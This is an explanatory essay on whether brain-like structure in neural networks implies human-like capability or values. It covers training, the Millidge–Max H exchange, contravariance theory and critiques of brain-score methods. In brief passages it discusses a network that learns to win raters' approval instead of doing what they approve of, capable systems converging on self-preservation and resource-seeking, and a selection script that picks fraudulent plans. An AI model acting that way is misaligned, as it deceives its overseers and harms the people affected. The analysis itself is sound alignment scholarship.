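# How far structural similarity between artificial neural networks and brains implies similar behaviour or values

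## What "structure", "behaviour" and "values" mean here

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many simple, connected units. It learns when a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections. Brains also learn through changes in the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons, and engineers deliberately borrowed this idea. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, lists four principles that deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) takes from neuroscience: neurons as the units of computation, synapses as adjustable parameters, non-linear responses, and depth.

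A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can finish a sentence, explain a joke, or guess what a stranger in trouble would like to happen next. So can a person who has read widely, and both acquired these abilities through changes in connection strength. Whether we should expect them to want similar things depends on which similarity we mean, because a network can resemble a brain in its wiring plan but not in how it learns, or the reverse. It also matters whether we are inferring abilities or wants, because a network could be able to do what people do without wanting what they want.

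### How a network gets its weights

Each unit in a network multiplies every incoming number by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's are the adjustable connection strengths, called weights, and b is another adjustable number. The function f might, for instance, replace every negative total with zero. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, liken the output to the firing rate of an idealised neuron that responds instantly and never needs to recover.

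One unit does very little, but enough of them, even in a single layer between input and output, can approximate any continuous function. So we can infer almost nothing about whether two systems behave alike from the fact that both are neural networks. Their behaviour depends almost entirely on how their units are arranged and on their weights.

The weights usually start as small random numbers, and a network in this state is called untrained. In each of many training cycles, the network receives an example, and the training procedure computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and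 η sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, the network's output is an action. Some outcomes count as rewarding, and training shifts the weights towards actions that bring more reward, rather than comparing each action with a correct answer.

Language models are trained in stages. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining as a task in which the model predicts a missing token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual token and sends the error back through the network. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7. The loss does not measure whether the text is kind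 or true, so the model lowers its loss on a cruel passage by predicting the cruel next word.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. The architecture stays the same, and the weights start at their pretrained values. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. They often use human ratings of the model's answers as the reward.

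### The parts of the brain that matter

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and it handles much of perception, language and planning. The structures beneath it are called subcortical. Some of them form the reward circuits, which respond to things like food and pain, release signalling chemicals such as dopamine, and produce many of a person's basic motives.

Much of what researchers know about activity in the human brain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by a few seconds, and each point in the image pools a very large number of neurons. These measurements are coarse, but they can show which regions a task engages. Mahowald and colleagues review scans of the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes. It responds reliably when people read, hear or produce sentences,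 but not when they do arithmetic or work through a logic problem.

### Four senses of "structure"

Architecture is the fixed plan of a network, its layers, connections and operations, before anything is learned. Most current language models share an architecture called the transformer, a stack of layers in which an operation called attention lets the network use information from earlier tokens when it processes each token. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) defines a network by its architecture together with the setting of its weights, and the weights make a large difference to what the network can do. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built around a modified transformer that only recognises chess players from their moves. It belongs to the same architectural family as a chatbot but cannot hold a conversation.

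The learning process has two parts that are easy to confuse. The learning rule determines how weights change in response to an error or a reward. The objective determines what counts as an error or a reward. The primer *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) presents a trained network as the result of optimising an objective within the limits of its architecture.

Researchers don't yet know how far brains share the learning rule of artificial networks. That rule, backpropagation, gives every connection its own correction, whereas dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in March 2026 that learning from such a broadcast works but is inefficient. His laboratory looked for a more precise signal in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni,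 Tang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers connected two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, activity in the other turned it away, and reaching the target earned a reward. As the mice learned, the two groups received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches where a neuron takes in input. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the mice learned less well.

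This is evidence that the cortex can send neuron-specific feedback, which many neuroscientists had doubted, but it is far from showing that brains run backpropagation. The signals tracked changes in the error, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also leave open how much the signals drive changes in synapses and how much they are part of the brain's ongoing computation.

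The experiment also shows why we need to separate the learning rule from the objective. The researchers chose which neurons would earn the reward, but the mice already liked sugar. Nobody could have worked out from a matching learning rule what the mice were working for. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, 2016) proposes that the brain optimises many different objectives, which vary between regions and over development. If that is right, a language model could share the brain's learning rule exactly and still have learned from very different objectives.

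Learned weights are the numbers set during training. Researchers can compare them one by one between two networks with the same architecture, but not between a brain and a language model, because there is no mapping from individual synapses to individual weights. Two networks with the same architecture and identical weights produce the same output from the same input, apart from any randomness the operator adds on purpose. If the weights are only similar, it is much less obvious how alike the networks' behaviour will be, because a small change in weights may or may not greatly change what a network does.

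A representation is the pattern of activity inside a network or brain in response to an input. It changes with each input, while the weights persist. In a transformer, the representation of each token is a long list of numbers that every layer revises. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights converts the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine what the model is likely to write next. This table is an example of a readout, the part of a system that turns a representation into an output or choice.

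Most claims that a network is "like the brain" are about its representations, because these can be compared across very different hardware. Researchers often measure this similarity with a brain score, which is how well a network's representations predict recorded brain activity. Representations can be similar even when architectures differ. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well.

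*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of representations in Anthropic's Claude models that the models can report on and reason with. When the researchers suppressed this set, the models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The set resembles the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness attributes to the brain, a shared hub that many specialised processes can read from. That theory ties the workspace to signals looping between brain regions. A standard transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers, so a brain-like organisation of representations has appeared in an architecture that lacks what the theory takes to be its basis.

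### Capability, behavioural match and values

Capability is what a system can do, and how well. It is best described task by task, because one ability can be a poor guide to another, even in the same person. Mahowald and colleagues point to people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, usually after a stroke, but can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

Behavioural match is agreement between a system's responses and people's, item by item, including the errors. Good performance does not establish it. Two students can both score 80% on an exam but get different questions wrong, in which case they probably approached it differently. Storrs and Kriegeskorte similarly argue that an image-recognition network's success at a human task is weak evidence that it computes the answer as people do. They cite a 2018 study in which such networks predicted which categories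 of object monkeys and humans would confuse, but not which particular images would cause the confusion. Researchers who claim a behavioural match therefore need to specify the level of detail at which it holds.

Chess players with the same rating have about the same strength and presumably all want to win, yet their moves differ enough to identify them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this on games from an online chess site. They discarded the openings, which players tend to memorise, and restricted one test to players rated close to 1900. Given 100 games, their system named the right player 92.6% of the time. Mistakes are at least as revealing as good moves. In a pool of 400 players, *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) reports 98.3% accuracy from all moves and 98.9% from blunders alone.

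A system's values are what its choices tend to promote across situations, as distinct from what it can describe or predict. A language model that predicts exactly what a generous person would say has shown a capability, but its own choices may or may not promote anyone's welfare. No single choice can settle this, because systems with different values can make the same choice. For example, two chess players might make identical moves for years, one for love of the game and the other for prize money, and an observer would learn the difference when someone offered them a bribe to lose. This definition takes no position on whether the system feels anything.

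Gurnee and colleagues found some sign of this gap inside language models. The workspace-like representations already existed after pretraining, but they did not seem to favour any particular point of view. Reactions belonging to the Assistant, the character the chatbot replies as, appeared only after later training. The evidence is indirect, since the technique mainly detects concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the researchers allow that a pretrained model might have a viewpoint that would be hard to recognise. Still, it suggests that much of the machinery for reasoning can develop before anything that looks like a settled perspective.

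### Where a transformer and a brain differ

A brain's state at each moment depends on its previous state as well as its current input, which *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) writes as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t). A standard transformer instead sends information once through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Attention provides a kind of feedback, though *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) considers it much poorer than the brain's. People also keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a deployed language model's weights normally stay frozen. What looks like memory of a user is a separate store of notes that the model can consult, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. A person also has a body to keep fed and out of danger, and is born with drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. A language model starts from random weights,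 so anything in it that works like a drive has to come from training.

Some of these differences are smaller than they seem. A stack of layers can imitate a looping network for as many steps as it has layers, and a model that writes out its reasoning can continue from its own earlier output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines newer designs that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Weights are not always frozen either. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 unseen problems. Adding loops or lifelong learning to a transformer would make it more like a brain, but would not by itself give it hunger or a liking for company.

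"Similar structure implies similar behaviour" therefore covers twelve claims, each linking one of four kinds of structure (architecture, learning process, weights or representation) to one of three outcomes (capability, behavioural match or values). Some are close to trivial, such as the claim that two networks with the same architecture and identical weights can do the same things. Others are bold, such as the claim that a network whose activity predicts activity in a person's cortex will share that person's motives. Evidence for one claim does not support another without further argument.

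## The argument from brain-likeness to human-like values

Inferring values from structure requires a mechanism that connects them. Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, proposed one in 2023. He started by asking how people, whose brains learn from crude built-in rewards, come to care about abstract ideas. Evolution could give the brain sensors for sugar, warmth and pain, but it could hardly give it a sensor for justice, and yet some people risk their lives for justice. Millidge thought that if we understood how this happens, we might get an artificial system to do the same, and that deep learning was already providing the components.

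### How a brain comes to care about an idea

Millidge describes two kinds of learning in the brain. Most of the cortex learns by prediction, much as a language model does in pretraining. This produces a world model, a set of representations of how things, people and words tend to go together. Reinforcement learning happens largely in the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, where dopamine signals whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. The basal ganglia receive the cortex's representations as input, so they can learn that a concept is rewarding much as they learn that a taste is.

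Suppose a girl grows up hearing adults argue about what is fair. Her cortex has to form a concept of fairness to predict what they will say next, and it can do this before she cares much about being fair. Then her parents praise her for sharing and scold her for cheating, and she keeps hearing "fair" near other words she already associates with approval. Her brain comes to treat the concept itself as rewarding. Because reward learning generalises between similar representations, the effect spreads to cases her parents never mentioned. The cortex also sends signals back to the reward circuits, so the thought of having acted fairly can become a reward in its own right and train further habits of thought. So as an adult, she might return a lost wallet even when nobody is watching.

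On this account, culture has the most influence when basic needs are met. Hunger drives a starving person to look for food, but the built-in rewards give a warm, well-fed person little guidance about how to spend an afternoon. Millidge thinks that people in this position ask themselves what they *should* do, and that the answer comes largely from their culture.

He drew partly on shard theory, proposed by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. If values form like this, no part of the brain holds a fixed goal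 and checks every decision against it, and we should expect people to contradict themselves and to change their minds after a good conversation, as they do.

Millidge called his account speculative and expected many of its details to be wrong. Several people who discussed it with him, including Steven Byrnes, thought it underrated innate social drives. A well-fed person still wants to impress their friends, and that desire may be as basic as hunger. Millidge agreed that status is innately rewarding, but said culture determines what earns it, so the same drive can produce very different behaviour in different places. The disagreement matters for AI because a language model learns cultural concepts from its training text but does not start with a drive for status.

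### The inference, step by step

By 2023 Millidge could point to an artificial counterpart for most of the parts he considered important. Pretraining builds a world model out of human language. A searchable store of documents performs some of the functions of long-term memory. Fine-tuning on human ratings applies reinforcement learning to a system that already has concepts such as honesty and cruelty.

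Millidge also thought he saw reward spreading between related concepts, as it does in people. At the time, ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but refuse to write one about Donald Trump. Millidge doubted that human raters had scored songs about either man, and suspected that the model had generalised from ratings of other political material. The example is suggestive at best, because OpenAI kept its rating data confidential. As he acknowledged, users could also get the same model to abandon its trained behaviour through contrived role-play.

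Millidge didn't lay the inference out in steps, but it needs something like these premises:

1. Artificial networks resemble brains in the relevant respects: they learn a world model by prediction, largely from human culture, and reinforcement learning then acts on its concepts.
2. Those respects produce human values in people.
3. Nothing else in the artificial system overrides them.

If all three are true, networks will have values similar to ours, or at least developers can easily give them such values. A weaker conclusion requires assuming much less. Brains evidently can come to care about abstractions, so developers could get a system with the same parts to care about an abstract value too. This leaves open which value the system would care about and how reliably it would pursue it.

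Millidge's position lies between the two. He expected networks trained on human text to form human-like *concepts* of value almost automatically, and better ones as they grew. He was much less sure that reinforcement learning would attach to the right concepts. He also worried that the result might not withstand users trying to subvert it or the system's own search for highly rated actions. So he did not claim that a brain-like network would have good values by default.

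One experiment supports the idea that developers can more easily give human-like values to a system with human-like representations. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024) trained agents on a "multi-armed bandit", a task in which an agent repeatedly picks from a set of actions and learns from the reward. The actions were short text descriptions, and the rewards were people's judgements of them on ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. Agents whose similarity judgements about the actions were closer to people's made safer choices while learning and generalised better. But the researchers supplied the values through the rewards, and the representations only made them easier to learn. Human-like representations would presumably also help an agent learn to be dishonest if dishonesty were rewarded.

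### Max H's counterexamples

The most direct challenge to the inference came from a pseudonymous commenter, Max H, who thought Millidge had explained well how people form values but doubted that we could learn much about AI from this. If a trader can beat the market, it makes little difference to everyone else whether she does it by explicit calculation or trained intuition. More generally, Max H argued, we can't necessarily learn much about a system's large-scale behaviour from structural similarity.

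The counterexamples were six pairs: the first and twentieth versions of the chess program Stockfish; a Stockfish written by a beginner and one written by professionals; a transformer with random weights and a trained one; a transformer trained on the human internet and one trained on an alien internet; the brains of a supervillain and an average person; and a supervillain and an average person whose life experiences were over 99% identical.

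Both Stockfish pairs count against premise 1. Two programs can look the same in a diagram and still differ in details that matter, so a resemblance between a network and a brain might leave out whatever is relevant. But every version of Stockfish is designed to win, so these examples are better evidence about capability than about values. The random transformer counts against premise 2 if the "relevant respects" are only architectural, and the alien internet counts against it if they include the learning rule but not the training data. Millidge's version avoids both objections because it requires learning from human culture.

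The supervillains are harder for him to deal with. The first has a human brain and presumably grew up in a human culture, which counts against premise 2. The second counts against premise 3, because something in the last 1% of experience, or in the genes, outweighed everything the two people shared. This pair is imaginary, so it shows only that such an outcome is conceivable. We would need real cases to estimate how often small differences have such large effects.

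### Tools, search and copies

Max H's other objection to premise 3 is that a deployed AI system contains much more than a network. A developer can give a model a programming environment, have it search through many possible plans, or run hundreds of copies in parallel with different instructions. No single brain can do this, and a person who imitated some of it by hiring a large staff would work far more slowly. Developers can also alter the network directly, in ways that would be experimental neurosurgery if done to a person. Max H suspected that such changes would increase a system's abilities without necessarily preserving its resemblance to people or its original values.

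In *Steering systems* (2023), Max H argues that a single reply from a language model probably does not steer the world towards any outcome, but that a program can turn replies into a system that does, by chaining them together and connecting them to outside services. A user or developer may specify the outcome in the prompt. *A decade of lurking, a month of posting* (2023), also by Max H, notes that hundreds of engineers trained GPT-4 while a single developer can write a script to link its outputs, and attributes most of the resulting agency to the script. That was a reasonable description of agents in early 2023, but developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models directly on long tasks, which puts more of the agency into the models' weights.

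The program surrounding a model could override the model's tendencies. Suppose a model asked for a business plan proposes fraud one time in a hundred. A script asks 500 copies for a plan and keeps the one with the highest predicted profit. If the copies answer independently, the chance that at least one proposes fraud is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If fraudulent plans also have the highest predicted profit, the system as a whole will almost always choose fraud, even though each copy still proposes it only one time in a hundred.

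A script could also make the system more honest than the model inside it, for example by passing every plan to a strict auditor. Tools need not change a system's aims either, just as a calculator doesn't make a kind person less kind. But because the software around a model can change how the system behaves, premise 3 is a claim about the whole deployed system, and comparing the network alone with a brain can't establish it.

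### What the two sides agree on

Earlier in the exchange, Millidge had partly answered this kind of objection. He expected the first very capable AI systems to consist of reinforcement learning around a world model, or perhaps just a language model that planned by prompting itself repeatedly. He thought either design would be much closer to a person than to an ideal maximiser, a hypothetical agent that evaluates every option against one fixed goal. Explicit maximising takes an enormous amount of computation in a complicated world, so people and networks both rely on learned shortcuts. This answers the view that the first such systems will be ideal maximisers, but it doesn't show that learned shortcuts will serve good goals. Max H had already pointed out that either kind of system could be deadly if directed at the wrong goals.

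Millidge and Max H came closest to agreement over an example that Max H had offered as an objection. Max H claimed to care about "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and took this as evidence that some people pursue a single large goal. Millidge replied that the example perfectly illustrated his own point, because nobody is born with a reward for such an abstract idea, yet Max H's brain had come to value it. Max H agreed that an artificial system with a similar architecture could probably do the same, but doubted that anyone would build such a system before other kinds of AI.

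So Max H and Millidge both accept the weaker conclusion, and both accept that if developers can easily point a system at an abstract value, they can also point it at a terrible one. Max H thought that a world where this was easy would have better odds of a good outcome but also much higher odds of suffering on an enormous scale. Millidge agreed, and said that preventing such suffering would take some form of social agreement or government, since no alignment technique could do it.

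Millidge also conceded that his picture might fail for systems far beyond human ability, and that people are not well-behaved enough to be a good template. He hoped to leave out the innate drives for status and power, which he thought caused much of what is dangerous in people, and to keep the ideals that people write down. This weakens the argument somewhat, because the more of the human motivational system a developer leaves out, the less evidence humans provide that the rest will work. Perhaps a concept of justice can guide behaviour without any social drive to support it, but no human example shows this, because people have both.

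How much this matters depends on how close an AI's values need to be to ours. Millidge pointed out that no two people share exactly the same concepts, so if any mismatch were fatal, aligning an AI with human values would be hopeless. He thought the early evidence from language models suggested that some mismatch is tolerable, though he noted that those models were not yet full agents.

### Do hard tasks fix aims as well as methods?

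Max H also offered an explanation of why networks resemble brains at all, which is that the shared structures are useful for almost any kind of work, whatever the worker's values. If so, finding the structures tells us little about the values. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Write S for the observation that a system has brain-like structure. Then:

odds of human-like values after seeing S = odds before × P(S | human-like values) / P(S | other values)

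If capable systems develop brain-like structure 90% of the time whatever they value, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and observing that structure should not change our estimate of whether a system has human-like values. This undermines the strong conclusion but not the weaker one, since a structure that is useful for pursuing any value is also useful for pursuing justice.

Some theory supports the idea that useful structures recur. In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins proposed the "contravariance" principle, which holds that, among networks of a fixed size, a harder task has a less varied set of solutions. For example, many quite different networks can tell a bright picture from a dark one, but far fewer can recognise a partly hidden dog from any angle and in any light. Two systems that both manage the hard task are therefore more likely to resemble each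 other internally, even if one evolved and engineers trained the other.

The intuition is incomplete because having fewer solutions does not guarantee that they are close together. The equation x² = 10,000 has only two solutions, which are 200 apart, while the inequality x² < 1 has infinitely many, all within 2 of each other. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the principle that deals with this problem for certain layered networks. Two networks match in the paper's loose sense if a linear formula (multiply by fixed numbers, add, and shift) converts the activity in a layer of one into the activity in a layer of the other. They match in the strict sense if their individual units correspond one to one, apart from their order and scale.

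Their first theorem is that when two networks match loosely, a harder task guarantees that more of their units match strictly. Let d be the number of units in a layer of the first network, and let m be the smallest number of them that must do non-linear work for any network of that design to perform the task well enough. If the two networks match loosely at this layer and the next, then at least a fraction m/d of the units in this layer have an exact partner in the second network. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the task requires 90 of them, at least 90% have an exact partner.

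The proof for one common type of unit, which replaces negative totals with zero, relies on the bend in the unit's response at zero. A linear formula can stretch or tilt a bend but cannot remove it, so the bends in the two networks have to line up. A second theorem shows that, for networks with no spare units, a loose match at the final layer spreads backwards through the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable on hard enough tasks. Brains are messier than the networks in the theorems, and large language models may have plenty of spare units, so how far the result applies to either is partly an empirical question.

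Still, suppose it carries over completely. The theorems concern two networks that solve the *same* task, so anyone applying them must specify the aim first. We can model a simple decision-maker as a system that picks the action a with the highest U(f(s, a)), where s is the situation, f predicts what will happen and U scores the outcome. The difficulty of the world constrains f, because there are few good ways to predict complicated events, but it puts no similar constraint on U. A nurse who wants to comfort a recent widow and a swindler who wants her savings both need to know what she fears, whom she trusts and how she will take a kind word. The harder she is to read, the more similar their understanding of her has to be, but they will still use it to do very different things.

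Systems that perform hard tasks may converge on some aims. An agent with almost any long-term project does better if it keeps functioning and has resources, so we might expect many capable systems to seek both. People want these things too, but these desires are among the human values that Millidge hoped not to reproduce.

Convergence on methods may also stop once a system surpasses human ability. Max H suggested that as AI systems approach the most useful structures, they will have less room to resemble people, unless human thinking is already close to optimal. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas, such as control of the centre of the board, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more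 to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. This suggests that likeness to people could rise as a system approaches human ability and then fall. That pattern is consistent with the contravariance principle, which compares systems that perform the same task equally well. When a commenter raised a similar worry about concepts of value, Millidge replied that these concepts appear directly in language models' training text, so there is good reason for the models to learn them, even if they also learn others that we would struggle to understand.

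The best argument for extending contravariance to values treats good conduct as the hard task. If developers trained networks on people's judgements of a vast range of difficult situations, few networks would pass, and those that did might have to share aims as well as understanding. But we would not know which aims they shared. A network whose goal is to do what the judges approve of and one whose goal is to win the judges' approval could earn the same scores as long as the judges could not be fooled, and the second might well be the simpler solution. People also acquired their values differently, from innate drives and years of living with one another, so the networks could all converge on values that differ from ours.

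## How resemblance to a brain is measured, and what a high score shows

Millidge's first premise was that artificial networks resemble brains in the respects that produce human values. Since nobody can compare synapses with weights one by one, most direct evidence comes from comparing activity. Researchers give a network and a person the same sentences or pictures and measure how closely their responses correspond. In 2021 a language model reached the highest score that one such test allowed. How strongly that score supports the premise depends on how researchers calculate it and on what else could have produced it.

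### Predicting the brain from the network

The usual method is linear prediction. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, describe a dataset that many studies have used. Ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time, with each sentence shown for four seconds. The scans give one number per sentence for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. Researchers feed the same sentences to a language model and record the activity in one of its layers. For GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, this gives 1,600 numbers per sentence.

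The next step is to find a formula that converts the model's activity into the brain's. For each voxel, the predicted response to a sentence is

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₆₀₀x₁₆₀₀

where the x's are the model's activity and the b's are coefficients that the researchers fit on some of the sentences. The larger part of the experiment had only 384 sentences, so a formula with 1,600 coefficients could fit them perfectly, noise included, and then fail on new ones. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which picks the b's that minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣb². The second term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets how heavily.

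The researchers use the fitted formula to predict responses to sentences they left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation r between the predicted and actual responses. r is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Even a perfect model would not reach 1, because a voxel responds a little differently each time the same person reads the same sentence. Researchers therefore estimate how high r could go, often by predicting one person's responses from other people's. This estimate is called the noise ceiling, c. The brain score is r / c, so a correlation of 0.3 with a ceiling of 0.4 gives a score of 75%.

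A weak prediction can therefore earn a high percentage if the ceiling is low. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, calculated that GPT2-XL accounted for 3.2% of the variance in held-out responses in one part of the passage experiment and 3.7% in the other, before any correction for noise. The ceiling also depends partly on how researchers choose to estimate it. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, estimated it both by predicting one person from another and by predicting one person from the average of everyone else. The second ceiling was much higher, because averaging removes noise. A network that reaches the lower ceiling may therefore fall well short of the higher one.

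Many changes to a network leave its brain score the same. If we rotated its patterns of activity, or mixed its units together in any way that a linear formula can reverse, the regression would undo the change. Ridge regression is somewhat sensitive to stretching, because it penalizes large coefficients. Extra content in the network need not lower the score, since the regression can give it coefficients near zero. A network could therefore represent everything that a patch of cortex represents, along with many things that no brain does, and still get a perfect score.

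### Comparing what each system treats as similar

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't involve fitting a formula. Suppose we show a network and a person pictures of a dog, a wolf and a teapot. For each pair of pictures i and j, we calculate how different the two patterns of activity are:

D_ij = 1 − r(x_i, x_j)

where x_i is the list of every unit's activity in response to picture i. This gives a table of dissimilarities for the network, in which the dog and the wolf are presumably close together and the teapot is far from both. We build another table from the person's voxels in the same way. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables, r(D_network, D_brain), taken over all the pairs. Höfling and colleagues tested networks on 102 video clips, which make 102 × 101 / 2 = 5,151 pairs.

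Because the tables contain only relations between inputs, RSA requires no match between particular units and particular voxels. Shuffling the units or multiplying every pattern by the same factor doesn't change the score. Rotating the patterns doesn't change it either in versions of RSA that use straight-line distance, but stretching them more in some directions than in others can. If a network's activity varies mostly with colour and a brain region's mostly with shape, their tables will differ, even if the network and the region each carry some information about both. Linear prediction could still produce a good score, because the regression could amplify the network's faint shape signal.

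The choice of measure can affect which network looks most like a brain. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compared networks with recordings from monkeys and found that common measures ranked the networks differently. They also adjusted random numbers until they were close to maximally similar to the recordings. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. Under some measures, including a close relative of RSA and some forms of linear regression, the adjusted numbers could score near 1 and still carry less information than the monkeys' neurons about which feature was relevant. The relative of RSA depends mostly on the largest patterns of variation in the data, and the information an animal needs for its task may lie in the smaller ones.

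### The 2021 result for language models

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), which Hadidi and colleagues describe as the most cited study of its kind, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used linear prediction to compare 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The first set came from the passage experiment. The second came from electrodes that recorded directly from the brains of five people as they read 52 sentences word by word. The third came from five people who listened to eight stories in a scanner. GPT2-XL predicted the recordings best overall, and on one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variance that the noise ceiling allowed.

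Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity, and this is the finding that matters most for Millidge's argument. Schrimpf and colleagues took it as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language. If they were right, it would support the claim in premise 1 that the cortex learns much as a language model does in pretraining. They also found that untrained models predicted brain activity surprisingly well.

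### Simpler explanations of the score

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, reanalysed the same three datasets. One of its members, Idan Blank, had also worked on the 2021 study. The team's main objection was that Schrimpf and colleagues had picked the held-out sentences at random, so they could fit the formula on some sentences from a passage and test it on the sentences in between. Brain activity changes gradually, especially in fMRI, so responses to neighbouring sentences are alike partly for reasons unrelated to language. A formula that gives neighbouring sentences similar predictions will therefore do well on this test, whatever the sentences mean.

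To find out how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no language. It gave each passage its own code, and gave nearby sentences in a passage similar versions of that code. With shuffled splits, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passage experiment, over 50% in the electrode recordings and nearly 100% in the stories.

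The remedy is to hold out whole passages. The test passages' codes then play no part in fitting the formula, so the language-free model scores zero. GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported that models better at next-word prediction had better brain scores, but this no longer held reliably among models that take a word's context into account. In the passage experiment, GPT2-XL's early and late layers had scored best with shuffled splits, but its middle layers scored best with whole passages held out.

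Better splits do not rule out every dull explanation. The team also asked how much of a language model's success some simple features could account for, using this formula:

Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_model

Each R² is the share of variance explained by the language model alone, the simple features alone, or both together. Suppose the language model explains 4% of the variance, the simple features explain 3%, and together they explain 4%. The language model adds one percentage point to what the simple features explain. That is a quarter of the 4% it explains alone, so Ω is 75%.

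Feghhi and colleagues applied this to the passage experiment, adding features in order of complexity. They began with each sentence's length in words and its position in the passage. Next they added static word embeddings, which represent each word's meaning as a list of numbers that is the same in every context. They then added embeddings that separate the senses of a word, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the computer device, and finally a representation of each sentence's grammatical structure.

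| Simple features included | Ω, first part of the experiment | Ω, second part |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Static word embeddings added | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Word senses added | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Grammatical structure added | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Hadidi and colleagues later got similar results on all three datasets. Position, word rate (the number of words in a sentence or stretch of speech) and, for the passages, static embeddings accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained, and results were similar for three other language models. Position and word rate alone accounted for nearly everything that an untrained GPT2-XL explained.

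Some of these features are more trivial than others. If a language model matches the brain because both respond to sentence length, we learn nothing about whether they share concepts. But static embeddings carry a good deal of information about meaning, and place "nurse" near "doctor". Adding them raised Ω from 39% to 81% in the first part of the passage experiment, which suggests that much of the match concerns what the words mean. Word position may also stand in for comprehension, because activity in the electrode recordings rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate position from comprehension. They also note that noisy recordings from few people may put large models at a disadvantage against simple ones.

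### How far the criticism reaches

The team released the longer analysis as a preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, in 2025. A researcher who studies how the brain follows stories reviewed it in detail in *Open reviews* (2025), agreeing that shuffling was a mistake but worrying that readers would dismiss the whole field because of it. Many other groups had held out continuous stretches of data or entire stories. One had found the link between next-word prediction and brain activity in samples of about 100 people, and another in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories.

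The reviewer also thought the three datasets were odd. They came from ten, five and five people, and isolated sentences give a language model little chance to benefit from context. The team had also analysed only regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Such a region can still respond to every sentence in nearly the same way, which leaves little for a language model to predict.

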